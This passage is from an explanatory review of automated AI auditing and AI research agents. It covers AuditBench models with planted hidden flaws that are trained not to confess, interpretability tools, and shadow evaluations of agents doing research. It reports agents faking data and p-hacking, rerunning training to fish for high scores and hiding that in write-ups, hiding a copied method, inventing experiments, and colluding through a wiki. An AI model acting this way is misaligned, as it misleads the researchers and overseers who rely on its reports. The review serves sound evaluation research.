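which gives 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If Anthropic pooled many more than four, then either the investigators often fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the outer loop sometimes passed over a correct answer.

Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same model, so the agent may be worse at finding other flaws. The most important tools were interpretability and training data search, and an outside auditor would rarely have access to the training data.

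The other two agents had less to decide. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

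One hidden goal is a narrow basis for judging tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving uniformly positive feedback only to Anthropic researchers. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each way with two methods of training the model not to confess. This produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

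Their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since far surpassed. As it works, it keeps a research log and a list of candidate flaws, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain in their summary of the project. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten predictions, and it succeeds if an LLM judge finds the true behaviour among them. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it had at most one extra tool at a time:

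| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text), with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the model continues an answer that the auditor has begun), with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
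| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to the model's internals, though part of their lead comes from how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, with success above 80%. None of the tools helped much with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

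For the five tools that read or change the model's internals, the average gain or loss compared with chat alone also depended on the training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which did badly everywhere because it made models report faults they did not have. In the group with the 6.7-point gain, it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone. Steering towards honesty probably accounts for most of the losses in the right-hand column too. Activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a second kind of steering were the most useful tools, while SAEs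 and the logit lens rarely helped.

The benchmark compares tools well, but it doesn't test whether an agent can choose between them or decide when to stop investigating, because the researchers made both decisions. Every model has a flaw and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting everything. A real auditor must also recognize when a model has no flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models among its five targets. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. That is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

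### Behaviours that nobody planted

Agents also investigate real incidents. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, from September 2026, scores agents on how well they repeat an investigation into a group of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best models recovered up to 51% of the original findings, and more time helped. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the incident came from an internal deployment, so the choice of auditor can affect which hypotheses are considered.

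*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studies ordinary mistakes and oddities instead of planted flaws. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, flags unexpected behaviour, and has an agent edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, when asked about a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, describing randomNum(10, 2) as returning 2 to 9 when it returns 2 to 11. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused it.

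An investigation like this costs about $2. The researchers put more effort into choosing which behaviours to investigate than into any other stage. When the screening model had only a written rubric, it flagged dull and repetitive behaviours, so they rewrote its instructions many times and gave it a pool of 185 examples.

The experiments then served as a test of interpretability tools. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Cases counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The agent either had no tools or could make up to five calls to one tool that reads activations.

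One of those tools was the activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made these by training copies of a language model on about a million examples. Some examples ask about the instructions behind a conversation, some ask a yes-or-no question about a text, and others require predicting the words just before or after a passage, in each case from activations alone. To pass an activation $v_i$ from the model under study to the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at a placeholder token:

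$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \dfrac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$

The scaling makes the added vector as large as the oracle's own activation. An auditor can then ask the oracle a question in plain English. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best existing method of any kind.

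Interpretability tools made no measurable difference in the CHIVE test. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B, access to an oracle changed the agent's AUROC for telling true cases from false ones by −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. SAEs didn't help either, nor did natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

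The agents could not use ablation, patching or steering, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that observe the model without changing it.

### A weak tool or a poor user?

A tool may fail to help an agent because its output lacks the needed information, because the agent ignores or misreads that output, or because the conversation already reveals the same information. One way to tell these cases apart is to run the tool without an agent and have an LLM judge whether the output would identify the flaw, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. If it would and the agent still misses the flaw, the agent ignored or misread the output.

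Agents' poor use of tools explains many of the results in AuditBench. Text completion raised success to 58.0% when a second model wrote the inputs, but left it at about 35% when the agent had to write them. In two thirds of those runs, the agent never used the tool. Agents also sometimes misread the evidence they looked at. One model gets much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers. SAEs found features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding.

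A tool can also distract agents from traits they would otherwise detect. With the Petri summaries, agents detected a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But they detected its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because they questioned the model about a third as often and spent much of that questioning on ideas from the summaries. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes.

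In the CHIVE test, the tools themselves look more at fault. The agent did take their output into account, which sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. Giving it the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token in shorter conversations didn't help, so the problem wasn't simply that it queried the wrong places. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack this information or the tools fail to extract it.

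The agent had also already seen the prompt and the behaviour in the conversation, so much of the output was redundant. Such redundancy may be common. The team took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. Some AuditBench behaviours are similarly easy to find. For example, a model that flatters everyone will also flatter the auditor. In their summary of the CHIVE study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in Anthropic's safety reports have no comparison with an agent that reads only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the interpretability tools added.

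Planted flaws also suit these tools better. Training a narrow flaw into a model often leaves a concept, such as the secret word, active when nothing in the prompt explains it. In AuditBench, agents detected one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. When the parameter names in a script mislead a model, however, the prompt explains the concepts that are active. An agent that suspects hidden content has good reason to try an oracle, while one that wants to know why a model gave a particular answer should edit the prompt and measure how the answer changes.

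### From a doctor's complaint to a correction

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes having an agent choose the tools and also repair the model. In its example, a medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient, and a general practitioner asks why. The agent turns the question into rival hypotheses. Age may have lowered the recommendation directly, it may have activated a general representation of risk, or the model may have combined age with symptoms and medical history.

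The agent then looks for cases on which the hypotheses disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. This step matters because removing a component that represents risk in general, in the belief that it represents age, would damage the model's legitimate judgement. The kind of hypothesis also determines the tool:

| Suspected mechanism | Proposed tool |
|---|---|
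| A single feature, such as age | SAEs or probes |
| Information flowing through a circuit | Circuit tracing |
| An attention layer | Analysis of attention scores |
| A computation in an MLP layer | Transcoders, which replace the layer with a sparser, more readable approximation |

The doctor receives the explanation in medical terms and replies that the model gives age too much weight. The agent tries several corrections on separate test cases and compares how well each works and what else it changes. It asks the doctor to approve one, then makes that correction permanent in the model's weights and checks that the bias has not come back in another form, such as reliance on the date of birth.

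The agenda reports no experiments, and Barez calls it a proposal, "not a finished system". Other researchers have tested some of its parts separately. Activation oracles, which resemble the part that would read the medical model's activations, did well on planted secrets but not on natural behaviours. HyVE tests hypotheses about components, but it starts from a given component rather than a complaint. Nobody has shown that an agent can pick the right tool from such a table, or that doctors catch more errors with these explanations. Barez proposes to test the latter claim by planting errors and counting how many the experts find with and without the system.

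Two of the proposed checks look weak. In one version, the agent changes the weights until the component that reads activations answers "No" to a question such as whether hair colour influences the decision, then asks that component again to confirm the fix. The edit could change the answer without removing the influence. A better test would be to change the hair colour in the patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes, and the plan does include other behavioural tests. Barez also treats a successful fix as evidence that the agent found the right part of the model, but Mechanist's steering helped most in the model where it had found no clean mechanism.

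Permanent corrections also depend on the expert being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The proposed correction would steer the model towards jet lag, which Barez calls more rational and probable. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, so this correction could make the model more dangerous for later patients.

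## Knowing when to stop, dig deeper or change course

In AuditBench, the researchers decided when the auditing agents had to stop. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire left that decision to its own research agent, Scribe. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, the team gave an early version of Scribe some example code, the *E. coli* genome, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Evo2, the DNA model that Mechanist later steered. The team told Scribe to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. They kept the request vague partly to see how Scribe would break the problem down and how long it would run.

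Scribe returned a figure and several features. One feature, number 2812, responds to stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their preprint on Evo2, so Scribe picked out something that experts also thought worth reporting. However, Goodfire does not discuss whether the underlying model could have drawn on the preprint.

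The vague request was probably easier to satisfy than a precise one. In SAEScientist-Bench, an agent must find a feature for a concept someone else chose, and nearly every feature in the dictionary is a wrong answer. Scribe could report any feature that matched any known concept and leave out those that didn't. Since hardly any outcome would have counted as a failure, its success is weak evidence that it can tell a good result from a bad one.

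### Research has no unit tests

A software agent can check its code with unit tests, small programs that confirm the code does what it should, and keep editing until they pass. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent. A research agent has to judge whether an experiment is complete, whether the result is right, and whether to accept a null result or try a few more strategies. Researchers learn to make these judgments from experience, and much of what they know is unavailable to the agent, such as an old Slack discussion of a failed idea. Goodfire also doubts that anyone could reduce the most ambitious questions to a checklist or a fixed stopping condition.

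Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic about their own results, in three ways. The first was shortcutting. When a bug or a blocked download kept an agent from getting its data, it sometimes generated synthetic data and plotted the trend it expected. The second was p-hacking, which here means presenting a negative result as positive, for example by building the write-up around the one input in 100 that worked. The third, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing, was reporting a breakthrough when a bug had produced 100% accuracy.

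One of Goodfire's examples of p-hacking is an agent that described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines a classifier's precision $P$ (the share of its positive answers that are right) with its recall $R$ (the share of true positives that it finds):

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

If half of the examples are positive, a classifier that always answers yes has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. A classifier that scores 0.5 on this data is therefore doing worse than one that ignores its input. If only one example in 100 is positive, always answering yes scores 0.02, and 0.5 may well be meaningful. An agent needs to work out this baseline before it can interpret its own result.

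Goodfire's main remedy is a second agent that criticises the first. One version reads the finished experiment and lists errors and flaws in the method. Another watches the experiment as it runs and steps in when it spots a shortcut. A researcher can also discuss an ongoing session with a critic built on a different model. In one such discussion, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors the critics catch or how many false alarms they raise. Both models are now several generations old, and Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved.

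Goodfire also recommends running several agents on the same open-ended question. They usually try different approaches, one useful insight is enough to justify running them all, and agreement between them counts as replication. But copies of one model can share the same wrong idea, and someone still has to pick out the useful result. Goodfire names human checking as the main bottleneck.

### Two unpublished questions

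Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these decisions over several days of work. They took a central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. Agents can't look up the answer, and the graders, unlike ordinary peer reviewers, have spent months on the same problem.

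The first question was whether researchers can decompose, measure and control a language model's personas as positions in a "trait space", by changing the model's weights. If someone trains a model to be more cheerful, the change in its weights is

$\Delta_{\text{cheerful}} = \theta_{\text{cheerful}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$

This is a direction in the space of weights. The agent had to find a way to shift behaviour with such directions and provide evidence about whether different traits are independent. It also had to test whether a trait affects behaviour that the agent had not trained. The question is close to interpretability because it amounts to steering with weights instead of activations, but it does not cover how the model produces a trait.

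The second question concerned TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions about tables of data. It reads labelled rows together with new ones and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training. If the new rows differ from the labelled ones, its accuracy can fall without warning. Without the new rows' labels, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The agent could read the model's activations and gradients, and its approach had to use something specific to this type of model. This question is further from interpretability than the first, because it uses the model's internals only as evidence for an alarm and doesn't require explaining them.

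Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, and web access. Each could delegate work to subagents, check its remaining time and money, and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team set a five-day deadline, then extended it to six days when the first drafts listed experiments still to do. The team also fixed a crash in the scaffold and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no scientific help.

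The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews also impressed the graders.

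### Good first ideas, dropped within hours

The agents turned a research question into promising first hypotheses, which the graders found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when they had to decide what the first results meant.

The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, got some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. It also set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour nobody had trained. When an early test found no such effect, the agent dropped that claim and used its computing power to repeat the negative finding on more models, including Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters.

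That early test was too weak to settle the question. It used few training texts, all written by the agent or the model. David Africa, who graded the paper, thought these texts were largely why no effect appeared, because the misbehaviour the agent was looking for is hard to elicit even in good conditions. The main measure was also poor, because it counted how many of the model's words appeared on a list for each trait, and a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. Running the same experiment on larger models does not fix either problem.

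A short calculation shows how little a weak test can rule out. Suppose a test detects a real effect 30% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the hypothesis $H$ is true become

$\frac{P(H \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{null})} = \frac{1 - 0.30}{1 - 0.05} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \approx 0.74 \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$

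A hypothesis that started with a 50% chance of being true still has a 42% chance after a weak test finds no effect. If the test could detect 95% of real effects, the same result would lower that to 5%. Agents usually began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so by routinely rejecting ideas after weak tests, they ended up with their least interesting one.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offer no advantage for building such an alarm. Most of its evidence came from shifts the agent had created artificially. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He agreed from his own experience that the signals it had tried do not work. The agent probably interpreted those experiments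 correctly, but six failures cannot show that every other signal would fail.

Another of the paper's negative findings hardly needed an experiment. According to Nguyen's summary, the agent found that an alarm cannot detect a change in how the labels depend on the data, $p(y \mid x)$, if the distribution of the data, $p(x)$, stays the same. This follows from the setup, because the alarm receives only $x$ for the new rows, and these are statistically the same as before if $p(x)$ has not changed. The paper also proposed its own alarm, based only on the model's predictions. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 on artificial shifts to 0.60 on real ones, and Nguyen recognised it as a version of methods that others had already published.

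Kirgis and colleagues trace these decisions to two of the five failure modes they identify: poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs, and ineffective backtracking. Both agents often reran experiments and added checks, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither later abandoned its approach to start again. They could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that the question was still open.

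### Caveats in place of better experiments

A third failure mode was the agents' uncreative response to criticism. Each agent had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and many of its final objections matched those of the human experts:

| Human grader's objection | The agent's own final review |
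|---|---|
| The five traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| The measure is "weak and potentially circular" | How can a fixed word list measure verbosity rather than topic? |
| A few failed signals do not show that none can work | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
| The alarm repeats published methods | The alarm is "off-the-shelf and weak" |

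The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations fully but still gave it the lowest possible score. An agent that has hand-picked its traits needs to choose them on some principle and rerun the experiment. Africa suggested using the five broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality.

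There were exceptions. After its first review, the personas agent ran stronger follow-up experiments, and a fair comparison with a rival steering method overturned its paper's main claim. During the extra day, it also tried a new method on three GPUs for nine hours and reported that it had failed. Experiments like these would have been more useful in the first two days, when the agent still had time to build on the results.

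The criticism achieved so little partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Goodfire's critic agents would face the same difficulty, since finding a flaw helps only if the first agent knows what to do about it. It is also unclear how good the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate.

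### Unused budgets and forgotten instructions

The fourth failure mode was poor awareness of resources. The personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

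The last was instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best of the outside reviewers. A run of several days produces more text than a model can hold at once, so the scaffold has to compress earlier work, and the agent may then follow its instructions less closely. The team had also tried to prevent hasty decisions by blocking the agents from writing the paper for 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient, and both agents still committed early.

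To find out whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. It found a dataset with a real shift, an improvement on Opus 4.8's mostly artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, it also ended with a negative result, and the team saw no novel contribution in the paper. The study reports no grade from the original authors for this run.

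Opus 4.8 stopped with money left and Sol ran out of money with time left, so an instruction to explore for longer would not have helped both. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs of two trial runs and improve the scaffold, but this did not work well because it made sweeping changes based on a single example. Extended reasoning helped somewhat. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 had worked without it, skimmed the literature and written much worse papers, but the main failures were the same.

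### Recovering a method that people had already found

The TabPFN agent's ideas may have been hopeless, in which case it was right to drop them. The research group Epoch AI avoided this uncertainty by asking agents to match a method that was known to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Models that learn to code by trial and error usually receive only a score for each attempt. With SDPO, they also learn from written feedback, such as an error message that explains why the attempt failed.

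Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared each agent's gain with SDPO's:

$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline}}$

On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time it recovered 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

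Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Suppose an agent runs a useless method ten times and the scores vary normally around the baseline $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the ten will average about

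$\mu + 1.54\,\sigma$

and will look like an improvement. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such inflation in their agents' papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, which is easy to do with repeated runs, while Opus 4.8 had no score to raise and could make its paper more defensible by claiming less.

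Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. This is the clearest example of an agent giving up too early, because SDPO is known to work, so the fault must have been in the agent's implementation or tests. No model matched SDPO's original score, even when given the paper's text.

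Goodfire's agents accepted good results too readily, while Fable 5.1 and the agents in the shadow evaluations did the same with bad ones. In both cases, the agents didn't check whether the experiment could support the result.

### Two cases, graders who knew, and newer models

Two rejections are too few to show how often agents would fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the count, because they show the same mistakes in both main runs and most of them again with Sol. But both questions came from machine learning, and neither was about the mechanism behind a behaviour. An interpretability question with a quick causal test might give an agent clearer signals about when to change course.

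The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. In an aside in his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Part of that point was an unsupervised search for traits, which was not in the agent's instructions, so he may have marked the paper down for differing from his own. But a circular measure is a flaw no matter who grades the paper, and AI reviewers, who had no competing study of their own, raised many of the same objections.

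The team's expectations could also have influenced the result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They recruited colleagues with different views, who disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or could not abandon an early conclusion. The failure modes are therefore one interpretation of the logs, though the unused budgets and abandoned approaches are documented.

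Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who think tighter constraints would solve part of the problem. Better scaffolds could probably enforce page limits and catch unused review credits, since a program can easily check both. It is less obvious what rule would let an agent recognize that it has too few training texts to justify a negative conclusion.

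The most serious objection is that models have improved. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limit might have lowered its score in Epoch's test. Newer models clearly do better on scored tasks. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 improved on a record-setting method for training an image classifier quickly, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to do. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that recent models differ greatly in which experiments they choose and how they interpret noisy results, though none produced a fundamentally new method.

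One piece of supporting evidence in the shadow evaluation study is out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite a complex board game at which Opus 4.8 and other models did not improve over 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes. Epoch AI, which runs that test, now reports that the best models, starting with GPT-6 Astra, beat the median human on average.

Results for the newest models on open-ended work are less favourable. *Into the Unknown*, a test from November 2026, gave nine agents open research questions from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra did best, but none of the 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, partly because several agents reported experiments that never took place. These figures need some caution because they come from Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written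 summary of a news article. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested even newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, AI systems inside AI companies propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

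## Judging an agent by whether it matches published findings

The shadow evaluations needed graders who had spent months on the same question. It is easier to give an agent a question with a published answer and check whether the agent reaches the same answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (March 2026) tried this with published circuit analyses. Their agent seemed to do well, but most of the paper explains why that result is hard to trust.

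### Six published circuits

The agent gets 20 prompts, one component of a known circuit and the position in the text where that component acts. It has to work out what the component does, but it doesn't have to find the circuit.

| Task | What the model must do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
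| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Give a war an end year later than its start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supply the last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of one of several objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in a given box | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

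The first circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for sentences about Mary and John, without its eight backup heads.

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old. It can use the logit lens, read attention patterns and patch activations. In each round it reads the latest results, writes a few hypotheses and picks the next experiments. Its instructions require some patching before it concludes. Another call to Claude then groups the components by function, using only the agent's descriptions. Over three full runs the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

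Haklay and colleagues scored the output in three ways. For component functionality accuracy, an LLM judge (GPT-5) reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published role that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one. Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the agent's groups $K_1, \ldots, K_m$:

$\text{cluster accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{n_1}{|K_1|} + \cdots + \frac{n_m}{|K_m|}\right)$

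Here $|K_j|$ is the number of components in group $j$, and $n_j$ is how many of them have the published role that the judge matched to the group's description. Component assignment accuracy uses neither the descriptions nor a judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match, then reports the share that do.

The comparison was a one-shot baseline that also used Claude Opus 4.1 and received results from the same tools, including patching with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts.

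Both systems scored fairly high but didn't consistently match the experts, and the agent did about as well as the baseline. Some of the score is easy to get, though. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the MLP layers and the other contains all the heads, so anyone who can tell a head from an MLP layer can sort them perfectly. Claude also groups the components at each position separately, which makes the task easier. In the first circuit, two heads act just after the first "John", seven act at the second "John" and nine act at the end. Putting all the heads at each position into one group would place 10 of the 18 (56%) correctly without any experiments.

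### What the agent's experiments added

The tie shows that letting the agent choose its own experiments added little to these scores. Experiments in general may still be useful, because the baseline also had experimental results, including causal ones.

One run on head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), a name mover in GPT-2 small, suggests why. The agent started with logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. In three prompts the agent cited, the head put 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention on the recipient, and its output strongly promoted the recipient's name. The agent's first hypothesis, based on these results, was that the head identifies the recipient and promotes the name. This is close to the head's published role, so it would probably have earned full marks before the agent ran any experiments of its own.

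The agent then tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), a different order of names, three people instead of two, and sentences about companies. It concluded that the head works for human names and fails for other entities. This is a sensible way to find the limits of a hypothesis, and the one-shot baseline cannot do it. But the judge only decides which published role fits best, so it gives no credit for the extra detail.

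Judging an agent by whether it matches published findings also doesn't penalise mistakes in the detail. In its final description of head 9.9, the agent got the head's role right but also claimed that the head carries positional information instead of the name's identity. That is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens results, in which the head's output promoted the specific name it attended to.

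Haklay and colleagues consider the experimental process a key advantage of the agent but concede that their scores cannot reflect it. They do not grade the process separately, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured. It may matter more on other problems, such as explaining SAE features. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an agent for that task, argues that single-pass explanations often miss some of the patterns when a feature responds to several, and that an agent can find them by testing and revising. A circuit benchmark that accepts only one role per head gives an agent little chance to show this advantage.

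### When the published answer is partial or wrong

Some disagreements came from errors in the published answer. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous token head" in the published findings, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

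The label came from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Their previous-token score is a head's average attention to the token just before, which can be high even if another token often gets more. They acknowledge that score thresholds for classifying heads can be arbitrary. They were studying whether a model keeps the same algorithm during training, and for that a consistent rule matters more than a perfect label for each head. The label also has some basis, since a head that ignored position would put the previous token first far less than 42% of the time in a long passage. "Incomplete" is a fairer description of the label than "false", but an agent that described the head accurately could still lose the mark.

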